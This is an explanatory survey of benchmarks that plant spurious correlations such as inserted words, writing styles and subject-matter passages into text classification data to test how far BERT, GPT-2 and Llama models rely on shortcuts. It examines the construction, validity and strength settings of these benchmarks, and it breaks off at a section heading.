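# Benchmarks that plant spurious correlations in text classification data to test BERT and larger language models

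## Why shortcuts are planted on purpose

Text classification is the task of giving a text one label from a fixed list: a star rating for a review, say, or "toxic" or "not toxic" for a comment. A model learns the task from labelled examples, and it can pick up the wrong pattern from them. Suppose the texts are beer reviews. Professional critics mark harshly and write formally, while ordinary drinkers write casually and mark generously, so in the training data casual language goes with high ratings and formal language with low ones. A model trained on these reviews may learn to judge the style. It will then rate a critic's glowing but formal review as negative. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, use this example to introduce the problem. (In their own benchmark the style link runs the other way, with formal language going with high ratings, and it sits in Yelp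 reviews and in short texts labelled by emotion.)

The link between style and rating is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature of the text and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. The style is a shortcut, a spuriously correlated feature that a model uses or could use instead of the intended evidence.

An ordinary test will not catch this. It scores the model on labelled texts held back from training, which exposes a model that has only memorised its examples. But the held-back beer reviews come from the same critics and drinkers, so the same link holds among them. If 95 in 100 reviews follow the pattern, a model that looks only at style gets 95% of the held-back reviews right, and nobody looking at the score has reason to worry. The same model gets 5% right on reviews where 95 in 100 break the pattern.

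*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, points out that a model that has learned only superficial patterns can still do acceptably on test texts from the same source as its training texts, because the two share biases. Du, He and colleagues report that the accuracy of the language model BERT falls by more than 20% on data from a different source.

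### How language models classify text

BERT is a neural network with about 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it gained a general grasp of language from a large body of unlabelled text by filling in masked words and predicting whether one sentence follows another. To make BERT a classifier, a researcher adds a small output layer that turns its numerical summary of a text into a probability for each label, then continues the training on labelled examples. Most of the planted shortcuts in the literature enter during this second stage, called fine-tuning, through the labelled examples.

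A generative model such as Llama, Meta's family of large language models, produces text one token at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so researchers have to decide how to read a label from its output. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters an instruction to pick a rating, followed by the review and the opening of a rating field, and took the first character the model wrote there as its answer. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used GPT-2, an older and smaller generative model. Their prompt offered "A: negative B: positive", and they compared only the scores the model gave to the tokens "A" and "B", so they always got a label.

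Both groups fine-tuned their models as well. Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user describes the task in the input, often with a few solved examples, and the model answers. Learning from such examples is called in-context learning. The examples can also contain a shortcut, as Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* by adding a trigger to the solved examples of one label. Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model further on requests in ordinary language paired with good responses. An instruction-tuned model can usually classify text from a plain description of the task.

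Two scores recur in this literature, accuracy and macro F1. Accuracy is the share of texts that get the right label, and it can make a model look better than it is when one label is much more common than the others. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) uses a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic, so a model that labels every comment "not toxic" is 91% accurate. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where the precision *P* is how often the model is right when it gives that label, and the recall *R* is the share of texts with that label that it finds. The model that labels every comment "not toxic" gets 0.95 for that label and 0 for "toxic", which makes a macro F1 of about 0.48. The gap between the two scores is smaller for real models. In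 the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, BERT has an accuracy of 0.914 and a macro F1 of 0.834 on emotion data with a planted word.

### Finding a shortcut or planting one

Researchers can look for shortcuts that a dataset already contains, or they can put one in.

Spurious correlations are easy to find in natural text. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), "spielberg" is one of the words strongly linked to positive film reviews, although a director's name does not make a review favourable. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) stripped texts down to stop words such as "and", "of" and "the", shuffled them, and fine-tuned BERT on what remained. BERT told positive Yelp reviews from negative ones with 77% accuracy, when accuracy should have been about 50%.

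Still, this only shows that the information is there, not that a model uses it. When the same researchers trained BERT on whole film reviews and tested it on tweets, its predictions showed only a mild bias towards the stop words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) makes the same distinction with an example from MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high when the word "never" is present (an odds ratio of 2.86), but this doesn't show whether BERT relies on the word.

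Their system tries to detect automatically which surface patterns a classifier uses. One language model proposes patterns, a statistical test keeps those that correlate with a label, and another language model edits each pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's prediction changes, it was using the pattern. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label on MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, used six. On sentiment data, no pattern passed. Looking only at correlations would have given a partly wrong answer in each case.

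Researchers plant shortcuts because the shortcuts in real data are usually not known in advance, as Bastings and colleagues explain. To test methods that highlight the words behind a classifier's decision, they had to know which words those were. They therefore invented two tokens, "#0" and "#1", that occur nowhere in the original data. They copied some of the texts, inserted a token at a random place in each copy, and set the label to match the token. BERT models trained on the original and altered texts together scored at least 99.7% on new texts altered the same way. Models trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance, so the difference must come from the planted tokens.

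Researchers who plant a shortcut can choose how reliable it is, whereas a natural shortcut has a fixed reliability that often isn't known exactly. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) puts one of three tokens, one per label, in front of the second sentence of each pair. With probability *p* the token matches the true label; otherwise it is picked at random from the three. The token therefore carries no information about the label at *p* = 0 and always matches it at *p* = 1.

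The main advantage of planting a shortcut is that researchers can reverse its correlation with the labels. From the same held-out texts, they make a test set, where the shortcut correlates with the labels as it did in training, and an anti-test set, where the correlation is reversed. A model that ignores the shortcut should do equally well on both. A third version, the original test set, doesn't contain the shortcut.

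*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) shows that planting a shortcut can reveal differences between models that barely appear on the original test set. When 90% of the MNLI training examples followed the planted shortcut, accuracy was 97.1% with the shortcut intact, 61.7% with it reversed, and 83.6% on the original texts. When 60% followed it, the figures were 90.9%, 78.5% and 84.1%. The reversed score differed by almost 17 points between the two cases, and the original score by half a point.

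Bastings and colleagues found much the same. Models that had thoroughly learned the planted tokens lost at most 0.6 points, on average, on the unmodified test sets. Most of their training examples were also unmodified, so the models could learn the real task too. Some experiments with planted shortcuts still don't include a reversed test set, in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) plants punctuation marks in the training and validation data and leaves the test data clean. That measures how a model performs when the shortcut disappears, which is a less demanding test than reversing it.

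The drawback of planted shortcuts is that they are artificial. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, concede that their inserted tokens are "controlled proxies" for the more diffuse shortcuts of real text, such as shifts in style or word choice, whose causes are much harder to isolate. If a model relies on "#0", this shows that it can rely on a shortcut, but not how it would treat a beer critic's style.

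More natural features are harder to control. Eshuijs and colleagues swapped actors' names in film reviews so that one name was associated with positive reviews and another with negative ones. Grunenwald and colleagues reused the idea in 5% of the reviews, with Morgan Freeman as the positive name and Adam Sandler as the negative one. A classifier with ordinary training reached an accuracy of 0.870 when the name agreed with the label, 0.574 when it conflicted with the label, and 0.759 on the unmodified reviews. But the same researchers point out that these names may carry associations from pretraining, so the planted link may not be the only association the model has learned for them.

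Researchers can also plant a spurious correlation by filtering texts without editing them. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, filtered a set of Amazon reviews until every remaining review with the word "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. This method works only for features that are already common in the data, and it discards texts.

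An inserted phrase might also damage the text, in which case a drop in the score would be weak evidence of a shortcut. Tang and colleagues checked for this by putting the trigger in the prompt's examples and leaving the test texts clean. On the sentiment data, accuracy changed by less than five points in all but one case. When the test texts also contained the trigger, and it pointed to the wrong label, the larger of their two GPT-2 models lost about 50 points on one set of film reviews, a loss too large for damage to the text to explain.

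### From single tokens to style and subject matter

The early planted features were very simple. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) uses a toy form of natural language inference, in which one string entails another if both begin with the same letter, and adds an extra letter to the second string in every true example. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) uses real sentence pairs from MNLI and puts "0", "1" or "2" in front of the second sentence. In one variant the token matches the label only 3% of the time, so a model can use it to rule a label out. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) adds a similar prefix and calls it a "cheating feature".

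*Invariant Rationalization* (2020) used punctuation as the shortcut in film reviews. A comma indicated one label and a full stop the other, and the punctuation matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other. In the test data, it matched 10% and 30% of the time. Bastings and colleagues then used more complicated rules. In one version, a token counted only if a second token was present, and in another, the order of two tokens decided the label. They had in mind film reviews that contain phrases like "3 out of 10", where "3" alone means nothing.

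Tang and colleagues introduced writing style as a planted shortcut. They first tried letters, symbols, words and a whole sentence as triggers, then the styles of Shakespeare and the Bible. They said that inserted words and sentences often look artificial to people, and that a style shortcut is more likely to occur in real use. Later in 2023, *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* examined shortcuts based on the concepts that a text discusses.

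Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier studies for mostly adding letters, punctuation marks or words to the beginning or end of a text. They argue that such shortcuts are "easy to detect and unlikely to affect sophisticated LLMs" (large language models) and are inserted without regard to the text's meaning. Their benchmark has seven types of shortcut, ranging from a single word to writing style and subject matter.

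The complaint is fair as a point about realism, but it is a little harsh on the earlier work. The paper lists Liusie and colleagues among the studies of simple shortcuts, though they inserted nothing into their data. The benchmark's own results also count against the idea that simple triggers don't affect large models. After the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 is fine-tuned on emotion data with the word "honestly" planted in it, its macro F1 is 0.761 when the word correlates with the labels as it did in training, and 0.442 when that correlation is reversed.

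Later work has planted several kinds of shortcut. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) includes a correlation between subject matter and sentiment, in which reviews about ambiance are more positive than other reviews. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) asks a model to judge solutions to maths problems and adds a sentence of opinion at the end that a real user might well write, such as "I think this solution is correct". Grunenwald and colleagues were still inserting plain tokens in November 2026, because they wanted to compare different causes of a spurious correlation and needed to change one thing at a time.

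## The kinds of planted shortcut and how each is built

Zhou and colleagues sort their seven types of shortcut into three classes. Occurrence shortcuts depend on whether particular words appear in a text, style shortcuts on how the text is written, and concept shortcuts on its subject. They see this scheme as their main contribution. The data illustrate it, and others could build the same seven types into other datasets.

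### The three datasets

Yelp reviews have ratings of one to five stars. Zhou and colleagues drew 2,000 reviews per rating for training and another 2,000 for testing. They set aside 500 of the training reviews for validation, which left 9,500 for training and 10,000 for testing.

The benchmark uses four of the 28 emotion labels in Go Emotions: neutral, amusement, joy and excitement. This leaves 1,619 training texts, 100 validation texts and 680 test texts. The benchmark treats the four emotions as a scale of rising intensity, so it can plant a shortcut in the same way as with star ratings. Joy isn't obviously more intense than amusement, but a planted shortcut can follow any order.

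The Beer data come from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's aroma, appearance and palate separately. "Palate" means how the beer feels in the mouth. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), who introduced this collection in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, list it separately from taste. Zhou and colleagues took 2,000 texts per aspect for each of the training, validation and test sets. They kept four ratings, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, on a scale where 1.0 means five stars.

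Zhou and colleagues plant the occurrence and style shortcuts in Yelp and Go Emotions, and the concept shortcuts in Beer. To explain the types, they apply all seven to the same two beer reviews. The positive review reads "Great balance. Awesome mouthfeel." The negative one reads "The mouthfeel is, in a word, awful. Dead flat."

| Type | One altered review | Goes with high ratings | Goes with low ratings |
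|---|---|---|---|
| Single term | "Great balance. Honestly, awesome mouthfeel." | "honestly" | no "honestly" |
| Synonym | "Honestly, great balance. Frankly speaking, awesome mouthfeel." | any of 15 phrases | none of them |
| Category | "I wrote this review in the US. Great balance. Awesome mouthfeel." | a country | a city |
| Register | "The beer exhibits remarkable equilibrium on the palate, accompanied by an exceptional mouthfeel ..." | formal | casual |
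| Author | "Hark! A brew of wondrous balance and excellent mouthfeel dost grace thine senses!" | Shakespeare | Hemingway |
| Concept occurrence | "The aroma smells like slight bitter malt. Great balance. Awesome mouthfeel." | a passage on aroma | a passage on appearance |
| Concept correlation | "Incredible smell. [...] Great balance. Awesome mouthfeel." | praise of the aroma | criticism of the aroma |

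### Words, synonyms and places

For the single-term shortcut, Zhou and colleagues first deleted "honestly" from the data. They then inserted it at the start of a randomly chosen sentence, with a probability that increased with the rating. A setting called λ scales these probabilities and so controls the strength of the shortcut. A model only has to detect this one word to exploit the shortcut, and it can also use the word's absence as a sign of a low rating.

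The synonym shortcut works the same way, except that each inserted phrase is picked at random from a set of 15, such as "to be honest", "candidly" and "to come clean". Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether models can recognise such a set of synonyms and wrongly base their predictions on it. But the same 15 phrases appear in training and testing, so a model could learn them as 15 separate shortcuts without using their shared meaning. At full strength, about half of the 9,500 Yelp training reviews receive a phrase, so there are roughly 317 examples of each, which is probably enough for a model to learn them separately.

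The category shortcut closes this loophole. Every text gets an opening sentence of the form "I wrote this review in ...", followed by a country or a city. The training data use 150 countries and 60 cities, and the test data use 46 other countries and 40 other cities. A model can therefore exploit the shortcut on the test data only if it learned in pretraining to recognise the new names as countries or cities. Since every text has the sentence, its presence alone does not indicate the label.

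Zhou and colleagues took the countries from a US government website and most of the cities from ChatGPT, with some changes by hand. They give a more serious example of a naturally occurring category shortcut, in which online comments that mention gender or race are often labeled "toxic", whichever word they use. The planted version is cruder, and its wording is slightly odd in Go Emotions, whose texts are not reviews. The paper gives no other wording for that dataset.

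### Style

Zhou and colleagues knew of no text classification dataset with deliberately different styles, so they had Llama2-70b rewrite existing texts. They prompted it to use complex sentences and professional language for the formal register, and short, simple sentences and spoken language for the casual one. For the author shortcut, they prompted it to write as if it were William Shakespeare or Ernest Hemingway.

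Rewriting is slow, so they used a smaller Yelp sample here, with 4,500 training reviews, 500 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

Llama rewrote the texts on both sides of each style shortcut. This is a good choice, because a model can't exploit the shortcut just by telling machine-written text from human writing. If Llama had rewritten only the highly rated reviews, a model could have used any trace of machine writing to predict the label.

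To exploit the register shortcut, a model must detect a pattern that runs through the whole text, such as sentence length or vocabulary. Author style may be easier to recognise, because a few distinctive words might be enough, such as "hark", "dost" and "thine" in the table's Shakespeare example. If so, the author shortcut is closer to the synonym type than to register.

### Concept

Zhou and colleagues build the concept shortcuts by combining texts. For concept occurrence, they join each palate review to a passage about either aroma or appearance and keep the palate rating as the label. They mostly pair high palate ratings with aroma passages and low ones with appearance passages. They choose the passage without regard to its own rating, so it may praise or criticise the beer, and the only useful clue in it is its subject. To use this shortcut, a model must be able to distinguish descriptions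 of aroma from descriptions of appearance.

Zhou and colleagues say that earlier research had not investigated synonym occurrence or concept occurrence. The claim about concepts holds only under a narrow definition of "concept", since *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* had studied links between concepts and labels a year earlier.

In the concept correlation type, every added passage is about aroma, and its rating matches the palate rating. A model exploits this by predicting the palate rating from how much the reviewer liked the smell. This takes the same skill as the real task but applies it to the wrong part of the text. The model doesn't have to distinguish the two parts, because the overall tone of the text is enough to predict the rating.

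The anti-test set for this type pairs palate ratings of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 with aroma ratings of 0.8, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6, respectively, so the two ratings always differ by two steps on the scale. The pairing does not simply reverse the scale, since a beer with the highest palate rating gets an aroma rating of 0.6 rather than the lowest, 0.4.

### What a clean planting requires

The gap between test and anti-test scores measures reliance on the shortcut only if each text keeps its correct label, nothing else changes along with the planted feature, and the feature was absent from the texts beforehand.

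*VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, formalizes the first two. It divides the difference between a text and its rewrite into the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being judged, other unintended changes, and noise. The unintended parts should be small compared with the intended change, though they needn't be zero. That standard seems right for planted shortcuts too. Inserting one word meets it easily, but rewriting a whole review is much more likely to violate it.

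### Does a three-star review keep its three stars?

The prompts for the two registers include an instruction not to change the original meaning, but the prompts for the two author styles do not. If Llama rewrites a lukewarm restaurant review in Hemingway's blunt style, "fine, though a bit slow" could easily become a complaint.

Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of rewrites by hand and had GPT-4 grade the rewritten training sets from 1 to 5 on four questions. For meaning and attitude, a 5 stands for "100% similar" and a 4 for "75% similar". For added and omitted information, a 5 stands for none and a 4 for "a little". These are the averages:

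| Data and style | Same meaning | Same attitude | Nothing added | Nothing omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, Hemingway | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Yelp, Shakespeare | 4.81 | 4.12 | 4.32 | 4.69 |
| Yelp, formal | 4.00 | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.84 |
| Go Emotions, Hemingway | 4.00 | 4.04 | 4.64 | 4.37 |
| Go Emotions, Shakespeare | 4.00 | 4.20 | 4.01 | 4.99 |
| Go Emotions, formal | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.09 | 4.91 |

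GPT-4's grades are weaker evidence than they seem for Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the rewritten data are of high quality. An attitude score of 4.1 means that GPT-4 usually found the attitude about 75% similar, which is not very reassuring because the attitude is the label. Some of the averages are also suspiciously round. An average of 5.00 over thousands of reviews means that GPT-4 gave nearly all of them the same grade, and the many averages of 4.00 suggest the same. If GPT-4 hardly ever varies its grade, it can't pick out the bad rewrites. There are no grades for the casual style, which is half of the register shortcut.

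The averages also aren't broken down by star rating, so they can't be used to answer the question about three-star reviews. Zhou and colleagues call their checks "relatively basic" and assume that a positive review won't turn negative, but they admit that the labels of medium reviews may shift.

Other research suggests the worry is justified. In *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences* (2026), language models rewrote financial sentences under several prompts, and every version preserved positive and negative sentiment more reliably than neutral. When Llama 3.1 rewrote arguments in *CLEAR* (2025), the sentiment score fell by more than 20% in 46% of the texts and rose by more than 20% in 27%, with an overall drift towards a neutral tone. If Llama2-70b also drifts towards neutral, its rewrites may not preserve the extreme ratings either.

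The closest comparable test had more encouraging results. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) changed the style of each of ten restaurant reviews to match 100 others, and the sentiment usually, but not always, stayed the same. The reviews were all clearly positive or clearly negative, so the test provides little evidence about reviews in the middle of the scale.

A general similarity check won't catch the problem either. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025), many paraphrases scored high on an automatic measure of semantic similarity even though their sentiment had shifted. Zhou and colleagues were right to ask GPT-4 about attitude separately, but a better test would be to have people guess the ratings of the rewritten three-star reviews.

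Zhou and colleagues say that shifted labels would not affect the conclusions. This is true of random shifts, which would lower scores on the test set and the anti-test set alike, but not if one style pushes the sentiment in a particular direction. Suppose the Shakespeare rewrites are slightly warmer than the originals. The extra warmth would agree with the label in the test set, where the Shakespeare style goes mostly with high ratings, but contradict it in the anti-test set, where the style goes mostly with low ratings. Even a model that ignored style would then make more mistakes on the anti-test set, and the gap between its two scores would look like reliance on a shortcut. Nobody has measured whether this happens in the benchmark.

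### What else changes with the feature

Rewriting can also change features unrelated to the label. *RATE* (2024) presents a method for finding which features of a text influence a reward model, a model that scores the answers of other models. When language models rewrote texts, they also altered grammar, tone and other features they should have left alone. *RATE* therefore rewrites the text a second time, back to its original state, and compares the two rewrites so that side effects common to both cancel out.

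Zhou and colleagues get some of the same protection by rewriting both the high-rated and the low-rated texts, but this doesn't cover side effects that belong to only one style. GPT-4's grades suggest some of these on Yelp, where the Hemingway rewrites added nothing but left a little out, while the Shakespeare rewrites added more and left out less. Because Shakespeare goes with high ratings and Hemingway with low ones, the completeness of a text is now correlated with its label as well. The paper's examples show similar drift. The Hemingway version of the negative beer review adds the complaints that the beer is "flabby" and "sticky", and softens "dead flat" to "nearly flat as a pancake".

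Zhou and colleagues also describe the length limit on the rewrites as a trade-off that adds noise. Llama may stop before it has conveyed the whole meaning if the limit is low, especially in long reviews, or pad short texts with irrelevant material if it is high. Given the prompts, formal rewrites seem likely to be longer than casual ones. If they are, a low limit would cut them off more often, and the noise would be correlated with style.

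The category shortcut is much cleaner in this respect, because both versions have the same sentence in the same place and only the name differs. Concept occurrence is in between, because passages about appearance and aroma may differ in more than their subject. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, the source of the Beer data, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) had people mark the words that justify each rating. They marked about 21 words per review for appearance and 18 for aroma, so a model might get a weak hint from length alone.

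### Whether the feature was there before

Zhou and colleagues deleted "honestly" from the texts before planting it, because a feature's natural uses would mix with the planted ones and the researchers would no longer know the exact correlation. They built the synonym shortcut the same way, but they don't say whether they also deleted the other 14 phrases first. Some of these, like "to be honest", are common in reviews.

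A pretrained model keeps what it has learned about a word even after the word is deleted from the data. Zhou and colleagues assume that "honestly" is irrelevant to a rating. In *We'll Be Honest, This Won't Be the Best Article You'll Ever Read*, Hamilton, Vohs and McGill (2014) studied phrases like "I'll be honest", which people use to soften bad news. In five experiments, they found that consumers considered reviewers who used such phrases more credible and likable, and that the effect could extend to the product and raise what people were willing to pay for it.

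These phrases tend to introduce criticism, but the benchmark plants them mainly in favourable reviews. A pretrained model may already associate them with negative reviews and have to unlearn that, which could make the planted shortcut look weaker than an equally reliable one without prior associations. Bastings and colleagues avoid this problem by using invented tokens.

In the Beer data, the third condition requires palate reviews that contain nothing about aroma. Zhou and colleagues kept only sentences that contain their "true rationales", the words responsible for the rating of one aspect. Bao and colleagues had people mark these words in only 200 reviews per aspect and used a model to mark the rest. Zhou and colleagues needed thousands of reviews, so the model must have marked most of the rationales they used.

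The method comes from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), where it was least precise on palate, the aspect that supplies the benchmark's labels. About 80% of the words it picked for palate were in sentences about palate, compared with 95% for smell and 96% for appearance. Bao and colleagues used their own version, whose precision may differ, but some of the benchmark's "palate" reviews probably discuss something else.

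Even perfect selection wouldn't separate the aspects entirely. In *Comparing Without Saying*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of BeerAdvocate reviews by the same user. They found that reviewers often discuss taste together with aroma or palate in one sentence, and that the aspects share vocabulary, including "balanced". The model review in the benchmark begins with "Great balance", and it isn't clear that this is about mouthfeel.

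### Is aroma irrelevant to palate?

In real reviews, aroma and palate ratings are far from independent. McAuley and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.64 between pairs of ratings, including the overall rating, in nearly 1.6 million BeerAdvocate reviews. Nguyen and colleagues tested aroma and palate specifically and found a very clear dependence (chi-square of 384, *p* around 10⁻⁸¹). Because chi-square depends partly on the amount of data, this shows that the link is real but not how strong it is. The link is unsurprising, since a well-made beer tends to be good in several ways and a drinker who likes it tends to rate everything higher.

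*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* treated the correlation between a beer's aspect ratings as a nuisance that could confuse a model. To remove it, the paper predicted each aspect's rating from the beer's other ratings and kept the reviews where the prediction was furthest off. Bao and colleagues used a subset of that selection, and Zhou and colleagues took their data from Bao and colleagues. To build the concept correlation shortcut, Zhou and colleagues put an artificial version of the correlation back by joining passages from different reviews.

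The shortcut is still spurious if "spurious" means "not part of the task". The task is to predict the palate rating from what the reviewer wrote about the palate, and praise for the smell doesn't count as evidence for that. Whether the shortcut is spurious in this sense depends on the task, not on how the ratings are related in the world. McAuley and colleagues also wanted to fill in ratings that users had left blank, and they found that doing this well required modeling the relationships between aspects. For that purpose, the aroma rating is good evidence about the palate.

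Concept correlation therefore differs from the other six types. A model that relies on aroma would often be right about ordinary beers and would fail mainly on the unusual combinations in the anti-test set, whereas relying on the word "honestly" would not improve accuracy on ordinary reviews and might reduce it.

At full strength, the aroma and palate ratings agree in every training example, so the examples don't show which of the two the label refers to. BERT is given only texts and labels, and without a counterexample it cannot learn that it should ignore the aroma.

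## Shortcut strength

Zhou and colleagues can weaken any shortcut in their benchmark by lowering the setting λ, which runs from 0 to 1. They train models at λ = 1, 0.8 and 0.6. For six of the seven shortcut types, λ = 0.8 does not mean that the shortcut predicts the correct label 80% of the time.

### What λ changes

For the single-term shortcut, each star rating has a base probability of receiving the word "honestly": 0% for one star, then 25%, 50%, 75%, and finally 100% for five stars. λ multiplies these probabilities, so a Yelp review with *r* stars gets the word with probability

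*P*(word | *r*) = λ(*r* − 1)/4.

On Go Emotions, the base probabilities are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, from neutral to excitement. Five of the other shortcut types use the same probabilities. For the category shortcut, for example, these are the probabilities that a text names a country, and all other texts name a city.

The anti-test set reverses the base probabilities, so that every one-star review has the word and no five-star review does. Both the test set and the anti-test set always use λ = 1, even for models trained at 0.6. This is sensible because a smaller gap between a model's scores on the two sets must then come from a change in the model rather than in the tests.

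The Yelp training data contain equally many reviews of each rating. By Bayes' rule, the share of reviews with "honestly" that have *r* stars is therefore proportional to λ(*r* − 1)/4. The factor λ is the same for every rating, so it cancels, and the shares for one to five stars are 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

Lowering λ therefore makes the word rarer and its absence less informative, but it doesn't make the word's presence a less reliable sign of a high rating.

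| λ | Reviews with the word | Five-star share of reviews without it | Five-star training reviews without it | Best accuracy from the word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 6.7% | 380 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 11.4% | 760 | 32% |

These are expected values because the insertions are random. The last column assumes a model that uses only whether the word is present. Its best strategy is to predict five stars if the word is present and one star otherwise. It then gets all the one-star reviews and a share λ of the five-star reviews right. Each group is a fifth of the data, so the model's accuracy is 0.2 + 0.2λ, compared with 0.2 for random guessing. Even at full strength (λ = 1), it is wrong 60% of the time.

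### Strength as a shift in log-odds

Accuracy is a crude measure of a shortcut's strength because real models combine the shortcut with the rest of the text. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (October 2026) gives a formula for how much a shortcut should influence a model that combines the two perfectly.

The formula uses odds, the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in nats. Log-odds of 0 mean both answers are equally likely, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

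Let *Y* be a label that is 0 or 1, *x* the part of the text that bears on the label, and *s* the shortcut. Suppose that among texts with the same label, the shortcut is unrelated to *x*. Planting a word at random within each label guarantees this. Bayes' rule then splits the odds into two factors:

*P*(*Y*=1 | *x*, *s*) / *P*(*Y*=0 | *x*, *s*) = [*P*(*Y*=1 | *x*) / *P*(*Y*=0 | *x*)] × [*P*(*s* | *Y*=1) / *P*(*s* | *Y*=0)]

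The first factor is what the relevant text alone would justify. The second depends only on the shortcut. In logarithms, the shortcut adds a constant, log *P*(*s* | *Y*=1)/*P*(*s* | *Y*=0), to the log-odds of every text that contains it. (The paper calls this constant λ(*s*), which has nothing to do with the λ of Zhou and colleagues.)

In the paper's maths task, the shortcut is a user's opinion of the solution, and a setting *p* controls its strength. The sentence "I think this solution is incorrect" follows a share *p* of the incorrect solutions and 1 − *p* of the correct ones. At *p* = 0.95, this sentence multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, which shifts the log odds by −2.94 nats. If a solution looks 90% likely to be correct on its merits, the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:19, and a perfect learner would assign a 32% chance that it is correct. At *p* = 0.75, the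 factor is 1/3, and the learner would still assign a 75% chance.

The other two opinions, "I think this solution is correct" and "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct", split the remaining probability evenly. At *p* = 0.95, each follows 47.5% of the correct solutions and 2.5% of the incorrect ones. As a side effect, a user's uncertainty is exactly as good a sign of a correct solution as approval is in this training data.

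When five-star Yelp reviews are compared with two-star ones, the same formula shows that λ changes the evidence from the absence of "honestly" but not from its presence, which the accuracies do not show. The word's presence multiplies the odds of five stars by 4 at every λ. Its absence multiplies them by (1 − λ)/(1 − λ/4), which is 0 at λ = 1, 1/4 at λ = 0.8 and about 0.47 at λ = 0.6. At λ = 1, a perfect learner would never give five stars to a review without the word, however positive the review, while at λ = 0.8 it would just need stronger evidence from the rest of the text. In log-odds, the effect of the word's absence changes by an infinite amount between λ = 1 and 0.8, but by only about 0.6 nats between 0.8 and 0.6.

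This describes a perfect learner, but real models may use a shortcut more or less than the data justify. As one step in correcting a trained model's predictions, the paper also estimates the shift from the model itself by swapping the opinion sentences and recording how far its log-odds move. This measures the model's reliance on the shortcut, which equals the shortcut's strength in the data only if the model has learned the training distribution exactly.

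### Why 0.8 on one scale isn't 0.8 on another

Other researchers set the strength by the share of examples they alter. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) put a token such as a date into 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training examples of one label, and into no examples of other labels. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares 10% with 90% spurious data. In one of its settings, 90% of the preferred answers contain a planted feature and none of the rejected answers do.

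On these scales, the feature always indicates the correct label when it appears, even at 10%. Mateos Salles and colleagues define a spurious token by how little uncertainty about the label remains once the token is known. By that definition, their token is equally spurious at 25% and at 100%, because it leaves no uncertainty at either level. Yet the gap between their models' scores on texts with and without the token grew with the share of examples that contained it. Like λ, this share changes how often the token appears without changing what it implies about the label.

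The next table shows what a setting of 0.8 means on five scales if all labels are equally common. The third row covers the prefix token from *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*.

| Shortcut | Meaning of 0.8 | Best accuracy from the shortcut alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" on Yelp | 80% of five-star reviews get the word, and fewer of the others | 36% | 20% |
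| Concept correlation on Beer | 80% of texts get an aroma passage with the same rating | at least 80% | 25% |
| Prefix token, three labels | the token matches the label 80% of the time and is otherwise random | 87% | 33% |
| Opinion on a maths solution | the negative opinion follows 80% of incorrect and 20% of correct solutions | 80% | 50% |
| Token in one of two labels | 80% of that label's examples get the token | 90% | 50% |

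The first two rows come from the same benchmark, but λ is the chance that the shortcut agrees with the label only in the concept correlation row. It means something different for "honestly", so the two curves can't be meaningfully plotted on the same horizontal axis.

None of these scales measures how conspicuous the feature is. Mateos Salles and colleagues varied that separately, by inserting either one token or enough tokens to equal 5% or 10% of the text. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Models with a larger add-on relied on the shortcut more when one token was inserted in half of the examples, but generally relied on it less when the inserted tokens equalled 10% of each altered text.

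### How reliance falls as the shortcut weakens

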